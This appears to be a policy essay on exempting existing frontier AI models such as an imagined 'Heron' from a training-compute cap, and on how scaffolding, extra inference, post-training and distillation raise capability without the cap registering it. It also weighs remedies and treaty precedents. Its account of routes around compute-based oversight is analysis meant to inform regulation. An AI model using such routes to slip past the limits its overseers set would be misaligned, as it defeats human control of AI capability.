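American medical-device law shows how a chain of small differences can lead far from the original. When Congress began requiring approval for risky devices in 1976, it let devices already on the market stay there for the time being. It also created a route, known as 510(k), for new devices that are "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, usually without a clinical trial. The existing device may itself have reached the market through this route, so a new product can qualify through a long line of predecessors.

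In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such product, an artificial hip with a metal ball and a metal socket made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Makers had stopped selling some of the early metal hips because too many failed. DePuy recalled its hips of this type in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000. British data showed that roughly one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

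The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates these devices, applies a better rule when a maker changes its own product. The maker must seek clearance again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under guidance from 2017, it should compare the new version with the one the agency last cleared, even if it has made several smaller changes since. This stops a maker from gradually moving away from the cleared version through a series of unreviewed changes.

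For Heron, the equivalent would be to compare each update with the last version the regulator tested. A fingerprint shows whether two versions differ but not by how much, so the owner would need to keep a copy of the tested version for inspectors. Regulators should also not exempt a new company's model on the grounds that it resembles Heron. Two models can give similar answers to ordinary questions but differ greatly in how much they could help someone planning a cyberattack, just as the DePuy hip resembled its predecessors but failed in many patients.

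## How a capped model can become more capable

All the tests for whether a model has been modified detect changes to its weights. Heron's owner can sell a much better service a year later without changing the weights, because a model's results also depend on the software around it and on how long it runs on each task. A little further training, and training small models on Heron's answers, are two more routes to greater capability if the regime allows them.

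Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A technique has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as training with five times the computation would. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Any fine-tuning they required typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training computation.

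Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single one. Most techniques also help with only some kinds of task, whereas more training helps with nearly all, so a gain of 5 on a mathematics test would not make Heron equal to a model trained with 2.5×10^26 FLOP. Researchers have since measured several of these effects on much stronger models.

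### Scaffolding

Scaffolding, also called a harness, gives a model its tools and controls what text the model sees at each step. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported how much scaffolding mattered for one of the strongest models of the time. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games, and the score compares the model's number of moves with theirs.

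ARC Prize, which designs the test, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other, called the Provider Adapter, used features OpenAI had designed for its own models. It kept Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which condenses a long record so that the model can continue from a summary.

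| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost saved with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 34% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 51% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 54% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 60% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 44% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 53% |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is about 36 points or more at every setting. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter beat the standard harness's best result by 34 points. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster.

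OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize later found a gap at least as large in its own test of Astra.

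OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so the standard harness arguably failed to measure an ability that Astra already had. A regulator would have the same problem whether the ability was old or new. If it had exempted Astra based on its score on the standard harness, OpenAI could have raised that score by 36 points the next day without any training. But an owner can make this kind of gain only once, because the change can't be repeated on a model that already keeps its reasoning.

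A new model can still matter more than a new harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a bigger jump than either change of harness produced.

Results on other tests vary. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds on research tasks that require tools such as a web browser. Changing only the scaffold moved a Claude Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on scaffolding.

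In programming, the model seems to matter much more. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one scaffold scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the newer Claude Opus 4. Different scaffolds around the same Claude or Gemini model usually scored only 2 to 4 points apart. But scaffolds with similar scores may succeed on different problems. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five programming agents that all ran on GPT-4o. The best agent fixed 147 of 300 software faults, but together the five fixed 184.

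Scaffolding also takes little work to make. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), one small change to an agent's general instructions raised its average score in all four ARC-AGI-3 set-ups and in seven of eight maze tests. The change increased token use and made little difference to command-line work. Models can write scaffolding too. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, it wrote a set of tools for each game, including a route finder and a program that predicted how guards would move.

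A strong model can also build scaffolding for a weaker one. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, gave strong models 5% of the questions from four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, and had them build software to help GPT-5.4-mini answer the rest. The best software raised its average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Much of the gain came from code written for these tests, so it would not carry over to other work. But Heron could help a small new model in the same way, and because this involves no training, even a count of ancestor compute would not include it.

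A training cap does not register any of these gains. No weights change, and the computation counts as inference or as ordinary software development.

### More computation per task

Heron's owner can also let the model reason for longer before it answers, or have it write many answers and choose the best. Ruiloba Portilla estimated how far this can replace training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He concludes that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference compute, although these two token counts differ only 14-fold.

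Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a similar rate, with 100 to 1,000 times more inference than the most efficient amount making up for about 100 times less training. For mathematics and programming, they think 100,000 to a million times more inference can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training.

At these rates, large jumps require enormous amounts of inference. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord worries that heavy inference could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, that would take about 16,000 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla also found that, in every period he studied, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. A training cap therefore still limits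 the best performance a new model can reach.

An exempt model is much less limited because it starts far above the cap and may gain more from each extra token on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI trained with about a ninth of the computation. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, perhaps because the tasks were easier.

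His data are thin, come mostly from science and mathematics tests, and rely on estimates of training computation. They also leave out repeated attempts. The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues includes a system that generated 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and submitted the one a checking model rated highest. It had a gain above 26, at 200 times the usual inference cost.

Falling prices make this extra inference more affordable. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold if he weights the data differently and leaves out an outlier. Either rate would offset a 25-fold increase in inference within about a year. But much of the fall comes from smaller new models that match older ones. Heron's own running costs would fall more slowly, because only better chips and inference software would reduce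 them.

### Small amounts of post-training

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measured the effect of reasoning training, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. It estimated how scores rise with training computation in OpenAI's GPT series, then calculated how much computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was probably developed from GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several science and mathematics tests, reasoning training had the same effect as using around 10 times as much training computation, with a range from 1 to 100 times, but the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more.

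A comparison of two Claude models suggested that about half the benefit of reasoning came from the training and half from the longer answers that followed. If the whole gain is tenfold, each part is a gain of roughly threefold, because the two multiply. Reasoning made almost no difference on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined, such as guessing where a photograph was taken. The estimates depend on guesses about which models were built from which.

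Developers now get much of their progress from post-training. OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) cites estimates that post-training takes 10% to 20% of a frontier model's training computation, up from about 1% a few years earlier.

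A cap limits these gains only if it counts post-training compute and is set low. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP per run is 0.2% of the compute originally used to train Heron. Four techniques in the 2023 survey used 0.1% or less of original training compute and had gains of between about 8 and more than 26 on particular tests. They taught models to use tools, to browse the web and, in two cases, to check solutions. Heron's owner probably could not get these gains again, because a 2026 model would already have had most of this training. The limit leaves more room for methods not yet invented.

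### New models below the cap

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers can still train smaller models, including on Heron's answers. In the 2023 survey, a small model trained on a larger model's detailed explanations improved about as much as it would have with ten times more training. At that rate Wren, the imaginary model trained on Heron's answers, would perform like a model with a tenth of Heron's training, so one round of distillation would not reproduce Heron.

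Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding weights and then continue its training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the computation, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to one of between 1.25×10^24 and about 4×10^24 FLOP.

Ord has described a loop that could raise capability further. A developer runs a model with far more inference than customers would pay for, to get better answers than it normally produces. The developer then trains a new model of similar size on those answers and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether AI companies already do this with language models, but he found that cheap inference and smaller models have made it easier. Under the MIRI draft, each new model would have to stay below 10^24 FLOP, which would slow the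 loop without stopping it. Whether the inference used to produce the answers counts toward the cap depends on how the cap treats AI-written training data.

Companies with much less computing power already follow the leaders closely. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that open models trail the best closed ones by only three to six months. Distillation, published methods and skilled staff may each explain part of this.

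### How better algorithms loosen a fixed limit

A fixed limit in FLOP allows more capability over time as developers learn to do more with each operation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *F* FLOP after *t* years achieves as much as a run of *F* × *g*^*t* FLOP today. With *g* = 3, a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP after three years achieves as much as 10^23 × 27, or 2.7×10^24, FLOP today, which is more than today's cap for a whole new model.

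The factor of three comes mainly from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, they found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance had halved roughly every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another research group's estimate of about threefold.

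MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds much higher rates with a different measure. For each score on a combined index of AI tests, it tracks how the smallest amount of training computation used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. It forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Unlike the 2024 study, this method includes gains from post-training and distillation.

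A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Recalculating without them gave yearly rates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still considered the method unreliable, because the yearly rates for single score levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. Developers may also have trained newer models to do well on these tests. Even so, the critic's own forecast implied a 13-fold fall over the next year, and both sides agreed that threefold was too low for catching up with an existing model.

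A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, starts from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tested key innovations from that period and surveyed the rest, but could account for a gain of less than 100-fold in small training runs, which is at most about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the improvement comes from innovations that help more as runs get larger, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the research.

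| Basis of the estimate | Yearly factor | Work done by 10^23 FLOP after three years, in today's FLOP | Time until a new 10^24 FLOP model matches Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training runs, upper limit | 1.5 | 3.5×10^23 | 9 years |
| Main training run, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.7×10^24 | 3.6 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 6.4×10^24 | 2.8 years |
| Catching up, median | 16 | 4×10^26 | 1.4 years |
| Catching up, forecast | 20 | 8×10^26 | 1.3 years |
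| Catching up, weighted average | 60 | 2×10^28 | 1 year |

It is not sensible to extrapolate the highest rates over three years. They describe how quickly developers catch up with a capability level that another model has already reached, often with that model's help, and are weak evidence of how quickly a small run could surpass every existing model. They suit estimates of how soon Heron's exemption loses its value. For new models that go beyond Heron, the lower rates are a better guide, and the lowest may apply if the cap keeps all runs small. It is uncertain whether 10^24 FLOP counts as small in this sense, since developers have already shown that today's methods work in much larger runs.

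A regulator could keep the limit equally strict by lowering it each year. If the limit fell threefold each year, the MIRI cap would drop from 10^24 to about 3.7×10^22 FLOP after three years. A hidden cluster would then need only about 10 H100s, instead of 260, to reach the cap in 90 days. That is fewer than the 16 that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep without monitoring, so inspectors could no longer enforce the cap by watching large clusters.

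### Limiting inference

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for inference when they apply compute thresholds. A regime could also limit inference directly, as Aguirre's cap on running speed does for the largest services, or set a maximum amount of computation per task.

Either limit would make it harder to get better answers by using more computation, but would do little to prevent gains from better scaffolding. Astra's better harness used half as many tokens as the one it replaced, and GPT-5.6 Sol's used a sixth as many, so both would have passed a stricter limit more easily than their predecessors. A customer can also easily avoid a per-task limit by splitting one job among several accounts. Inspectors who measure a cluster's electricity use cannot tell where one task ends and the next begins.

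Limiting inference hurts legitimate users who have hard problems, such as a laboratory that wants a model to work on a protein for a week. Running more inference is also often the only way to get a better result from an exempt model whose weights nobody may change.

### Testing exempt models again and again

A model's ability can rise without any change in its weights, so a regulator could test Heron regularly, for example every three months. It would have to test the model and its scaffold together. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 4.6 solved tasks differently depending on its scaffold, and concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are hard to separate. Each test should therefore run Heron with its owner's software, the best public scaffolds, and ample compute for inference.

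Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer to cover improvements made after a test. Protective measures would start below the level of ability that regulators consider dangerous. If a regulator expected scaffolding and longer reasoning to improve Heron as much as ten times more training would, it could end Heron's exemption while the model was still that far below the dangerous level. A wide buffer would end some harmless exemptions, but a narrow one might not cover the later improvements.

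The tests are affordable. ARC Prize's twelve listed runs of Astra cost about $360,000 in total. If each of the 50 to 100 models that exceeded the MIRI cap in 2025 were tested on that scale every quarter, the tests would cost roughly $70 million to $145 million a year, a small sum compared with what the industry spends. Finding skilled testers would be harder than paying for the tests, and dangerous abilities are harder to measure than success in a game.

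A rule that depends on test results also gives owners a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection to any rule that applies only once a model shows dangerous properties. Independent testers would reduce the problem.

### Banning research on better algorithms

The MIRI draft restricts research that would make training more efficient and so loosen the limit. The ban would be hard to enforce, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips and carry the results in their heads. It would also stop work that makes useful models cheaper to run and, unless the drafters were careful, some safety research.

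If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a low cap already achieves part of what the ban is meant to achieve, because researchers could not make runs large enough to discover or prove the methods that matter most. The ban would then mainly add control over small experiments, where the gains are smaller and enforcement is hardest.

Such a ban would not cover scaffolding unless it also covered ordinary software work. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* improved scores with a small addition to a prompt, and no government could stop people from writing better instructions. A ban would also have to cover AI research that companies do with the help of their own exempt models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so inspectors would have to monitor how staff use those models.

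### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI rules to companies rather than individual models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one, though they stress that the amount is only an illustration. They compare this approach to American banking and insurance, where products change quickly and the law supervises the firm, whereas drug regulators can approve single products because a drug stays the same after approval.

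Their main evidence against compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many frontier models in mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's vetoed bill. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each used less training computation, a case that rules for single models don't address.

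To count computation, regulators would also have to decide whether to include failed runs, whether a model that keeps learning from its users is always in training, and whether a small model is covered if it is built on a better design that a covered model discovered. Using a spending threshold to decide who is covered avoids these questions, but any training cap would raise them again.

Supervising the company suits grandfathering because it needs no cut-off date. Heron would be supervised from the first day because its owner is, and so would the owner's scaffolding, its internal use of Heron and the small models it trains with Heron. Supervisors inside the company could see all four routes as they developed. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what duties the companies would have, so supervision limits an exempt model only if the regulator may also order the company to stop.

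The approach does not cover anyone who spends less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, but thousands of people can build scaffolding, and a small firm can fine-tune an open model. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that cheap enhancements would let many more people improve frontier models.

### How far exemptions weaken a cap

Some of the weakening would happen without any exemption, because developers below the cap can also use better algorithms, scaffolding and longer reasoning. The exemption adds a model that starts 50 times above the cap and can be used to train smaller ones. If later techniques improve Heron on suitable tasks as much as ten times more training would, the gain would equal about a year and a half of growth in frontier training computation at the recent rate of four- to fivefold a year. Tenfold is a rough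 guess based on reasoning training, which many exempt models will already have had.

| Remedy | What it limits | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Large training runs | All four routes, except post-training that the cap counts |
| Limits on inference | Long reasoning and repeated attempts on large services | Scaffolding, post-training, most distillation |
| Repeated evaluation | Any gain in a closed model that the tests detect | Open models, and gains between tests |
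| Ban on algorithm research | New training methods | Scaffolding, inference and methods already published |
| Supervision of the developer | All four routes inside large companies, if the regulator can stop them | Small firms and users of open models |

If regulators don't limit improvements to exempt models, the exemption defeats the cap when the best of those models are within about a tenfold gain of a dangerous level. Otherwise, it only narrows the safety margin. Limits on inference might cut that gain to about threefold, if Epoch AI's even split between training and longer answers holds, but they would not restrict scaffolding. A ban on algorithm research would keep new models below the old frontier for longer but would not stop exempt models such as Heron from improving, so exempt models would make up more of the remaining danger.

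Repeated evaluation and supervision of the developer work best together. Supervisors would learn of a new scaffold or training method early, and the tests would show whether it mattered. If the regulator could also suspend the exemption, a closed model would weaken the cap only through capability gains that occurred between tests or that the tests missed.

Neither remedy works for open models, because anyone with a copy can add new scaffolding years later. When regulators chose the cut-off date, they would have to exempt only open models that would still be safe after a gain of ten times or more.

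## Whether exemptions entrench the leading developers and states

Even if regulators tested Heron regularly and could suspend its exemption, the exemption might be unfair. The cap would shield Heron from new competitors, and Heron's profits would pay for more chips, staff and lobbying. Critics can therefore argue that an exemption makes a temporary lead permanent and rewards the companies that raced hardest before the cut-off date.

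This argument assumes that Heron stays ahead, that its rivals have no good substitute, and that they would have caught up without a cap. All three assumptions are open to doubt.

### How long an exempt model stays ahead

New models at the cap would match Heron within about one to nine years, depending on how fast training methods improve. Other exempt models would keep their lead for longer or shorter. If a model used *R* times as much computation as the cap allows, and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a new model matches it after

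*t* = log(*R*) / log(*g*) years.

The table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Its three rates are the upper limit that Gundlach and colleagues found for small training runs, the historical trend, and MIRI's forecast for catching up with an existing model.

| Exempt model | Training computation (FLOP) | At 1.52-fold a year | At 3-fold | At 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4×10^24 | 3.3 years | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |
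| Heron | 5×10^25 | 9.3 years | 3.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 15 years | 5.7 years | 2.1 years |

The times are counted from the end of each model's training. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so at the historical rate a developer could have matched it under the cap since about spring 2026. The exemption lasts longest for the developers that used the most computation, which favours American companies.

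These leads would stretch to decades only if something like the MIRI draft's ban on research almost stopped progress in algorithms.

A cap on each training run also takes away one of the leaders' main advantages. American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* in the policy newsletter ChinaTalk. If nobody may train with more than 10^24 FLOP, extra chips no longer allow a larger run, though they still let a company run its models for more customers. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own agreement, though their exemption would delay that loss.

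Whether an exemption covers post-training also affects how far it entrenches the leading developers. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computation rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. A permit only to run existing models would therefore stop the work projected to use most of the leaders' computation, and rivals could more easily catch up with the exempt models.

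### The lead that a cap would freeze

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. The newsletter's author would add two months, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts chips and companies crack down on distillation.

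The gap looks smaller when measured by test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3%. A small gap in scores can be consistent with a lag of months, because a few points on a test may take months to gain.

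A cap that exempts both countries' existing models would stop China just before it catches up if the gap is closing, but would not deprive it of a chance to catch up if it always stays seven months behind. Chinese negotiators who believe their country's newspaper reports of a closing gap would therefore see more to lose from a freeze than those who believe Epoch AI's seven-month estimate.

China's position also depends on what it learns from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation, published American methods and other ways of following the leader. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Under a cap, a newcomer would need to distill an exempt model to catch up quickly, so owners who refused to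 allow this could keep their lead for longer.

Openly released models weaken the assumption that rivals have no substitute. Shayne Longpre estimates that they are only three to six months behind the best closed models, and a company in India or Brazil could run one on the day a cap began. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have already switched from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would limit what Heron's owner could charge.

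But the substitutes would stop improving when Heron did, because nobody could train a stronger open model after the cut-off date. If a regulator refused for safety reasons to exempt the newest open models, customers would depend even more on the owners of closed ones.

### Signing with and without an exemption

Supporters of an exemption reply that the leaders will not join a cap that takes away their best models. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited the short lead as a reason not to delay, saying that "every month counts". A writer in Lawfare warns that American dominance in AI is "not a given" while China works to undermine it.

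An exemption may not persuade people who fear that slowing AI would help China. In September 2026 President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Global Times, 2026). Both men object to stopping at all, and an exemption would protect only the existing lead.

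Among developers, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to offering terms. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so they should keep the lead "as large as possible". Qian replies that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. If she is right, no exemption could be generous enough. ChinaTalk is more hopeful. It argues that slower progress at the American frontier would also give Chinese companies less to copy, so the United States could concede more than its officials think.

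States that are behind can object that an exemption writes their disadvantage into law. The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay suggests how Beijing might see an exemption, although the essay did not propose exempting old models. KPBS reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused him of "fearmongering", and that the commerce ministry, answering American complaints about distillation, said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry. China Daily compared the American companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware.

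Both sides' objections can be correct, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leading state loses 55 units by joining a cap without an exemption and 15 with one, because the exemption preserves most of its lead. The follower loses 10 units without an exemption and 40 with one. Each state also gains from avoiding a dangerous model, and the table shows the net result for two values of that gain.

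| Gain from avoiding the danger | Leader, no exemption | Follower, no exemption | Leader, exemption | Follower, exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −25 | +20 | +15 | −10 |
| 60 | +5 | +50 | +45 | +20 |

When the gain is 30, the follower refuses to sign with an exemption and the leader refuses without one. Both would accept the exemption if the leader paid the follower between 10 and 15 units. Without an exemption, no payment would satisfy both, because the leader loses more than the follower gains. When the gain is 60, both states sign under either rule. How much the leaders need an exemption therefore depends on how seriously governments take the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

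### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for an agreement that legally favours those who were ahead on a particular day. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had tested its first bomb only in October 1964. All other members had to give up nuclear weapons for good and accept inspections.

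In return, Article IV promised non-nuclear states access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI committed every member to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but set no deadline. Non-nuclear states also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs, which may have mattered more than either promise.

Most countries accepted the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts from its ban on nuclear weapons only states that tested a device before 1967. The treaty has about 190 members, so countries that are behind will sometimes sign an agreement that exempts the leaders. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign, and tested a device in 1974. Because the 1967 cutoff is fixed,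 India could join only by giving up its weapons. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea joined and later left.

States have argued over disarmament for as long as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has existed. Its original term was 25 years, which gave non-nuclear states a chance to demand progress before they renewed it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in exchange for political promises, including completion of a nuclear test ban treaty, which is still not in force. The 2005 review conference failed largely over disarmament. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed, though the final obstacles were a dispute about the Middle East in 2015 and the war in Ukraine in 2022.

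The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through cuts by Washington and Moscow. But the last treaty limiting those two arsenals has now expired, as Finke notes, and all five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons. In 2017 frustrated states adopted a separate treaty banning the weapons, but none of its 95 signatories is a nuclear power.

A country without nuclear weapons gives up a military option but loses no ordinary industry. Under an AI agreement, a country without an exempt model might have to buy a service that its hospitals, banks and armed forces all use. It could at least buy that service, whereas nobody sells the use of a nuclear arsenal.

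A rising power may abandon a treaty that fixes its rank below others, as Japan did with the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships, against 525,000 each for Britain and the United States. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that ended the treaty.

### China's reactors at Chashma

Negotiators also have to stop an exemption from growing after they grant it. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, has barred reactor sales to countries that do not place all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. Pakistan does not, but China had already built one reactor for it at Chashma and signed a contract for a second shortly before joining the group in 2004. Other members accepted that China could honor this earlier commitment.

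China later agreed to build a third and a fourth reactor there and claimed that an agreement from before 2004 covered them too. The United States objected that they went beyond the commitments China had disclosed when it joined. The group decides by consensus, so it could not rule against China, and the reactors began operating in 2016 and 2017. American objections also carried less weight after 2008, when the group granted India an exemption at Washington's request. Work on a fifth reactor began at the end of 2024.

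Chashma shows the danger of exempting commitments rather than specific objects. If an AI regime honoured every contract signed before the cut-off date, Heron's owner could produce an old agreement to supply "Heron and its successors" to an allied government. A closed list of exempt model versions would rule out that argument. The regime would also need a way to settle disputes without the accused state's consent. The MIRI draft lacks one because the United States and China both have vetoes.

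### Shortening and sharing the advantage

An expiry date is the simplest remedy, but it only works if it falls before the exemption would lose its value anyway. Finke proposes that an agreement to limit AI should last five years, with a possible two-year extension. At the historical rate of progress, newer models would overtake Heron before a five-year exemption ended, so its owner would lose little when the exemption expired. Expiry would matter for a model as large as Grok 4, or if a ban on research kept new models weak.

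Exempt states will ask for renewal, and the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that they may get it permanently. An AI agreement could instead let exemptions lapse unless a majority of the states without exempt models voted to renew them. The leading states would dislike that rule, but it would give the others bargaining power at every renewal vote.

Shared access would let other countries use exempt models without owning them. MIRI suggests offering members time on the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, along with technical help and lower contributions for poorer countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes altruistic reasons for sharing, such as promoting growth and technological independence in poorer countries, from the leading states' interest in winning cooperation.

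The owner's government can withdraw access, as foreign users of Claude Fable 5 discovered in June 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency has partly solved a similar problem for nuclear fuel by keeping 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which members can buy if politics interrupts their normal supply. An AI regime could likewise keep a sealed, inspected copy of Heron in a neutral country and give members a treaty right to use it. Each extra copy would increase the risk of theft, so two or three sites would be safer than one in each member state.

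Auctions would recover some of the profit that scarcity creates, but they would be less effective at spreading power among developers. Only Heron's owner can bid for Heron's exemption, so a regulator would have to sell a limited number of places for models above the cap. Suppose seven owners value a place at $20, $12, $9, $6, $4, $2 and $1 billion. If the regulator sells five places and every winner pays the highest losing bid, the price is $2 billion and the auction raises $10 billion, but Heron's owner, which values a place at $20 billion, still gains $18 billion. With only two places, the price rises to $9 billion and the auction raises $18 billion, but customers would have just two strong models to choose from.

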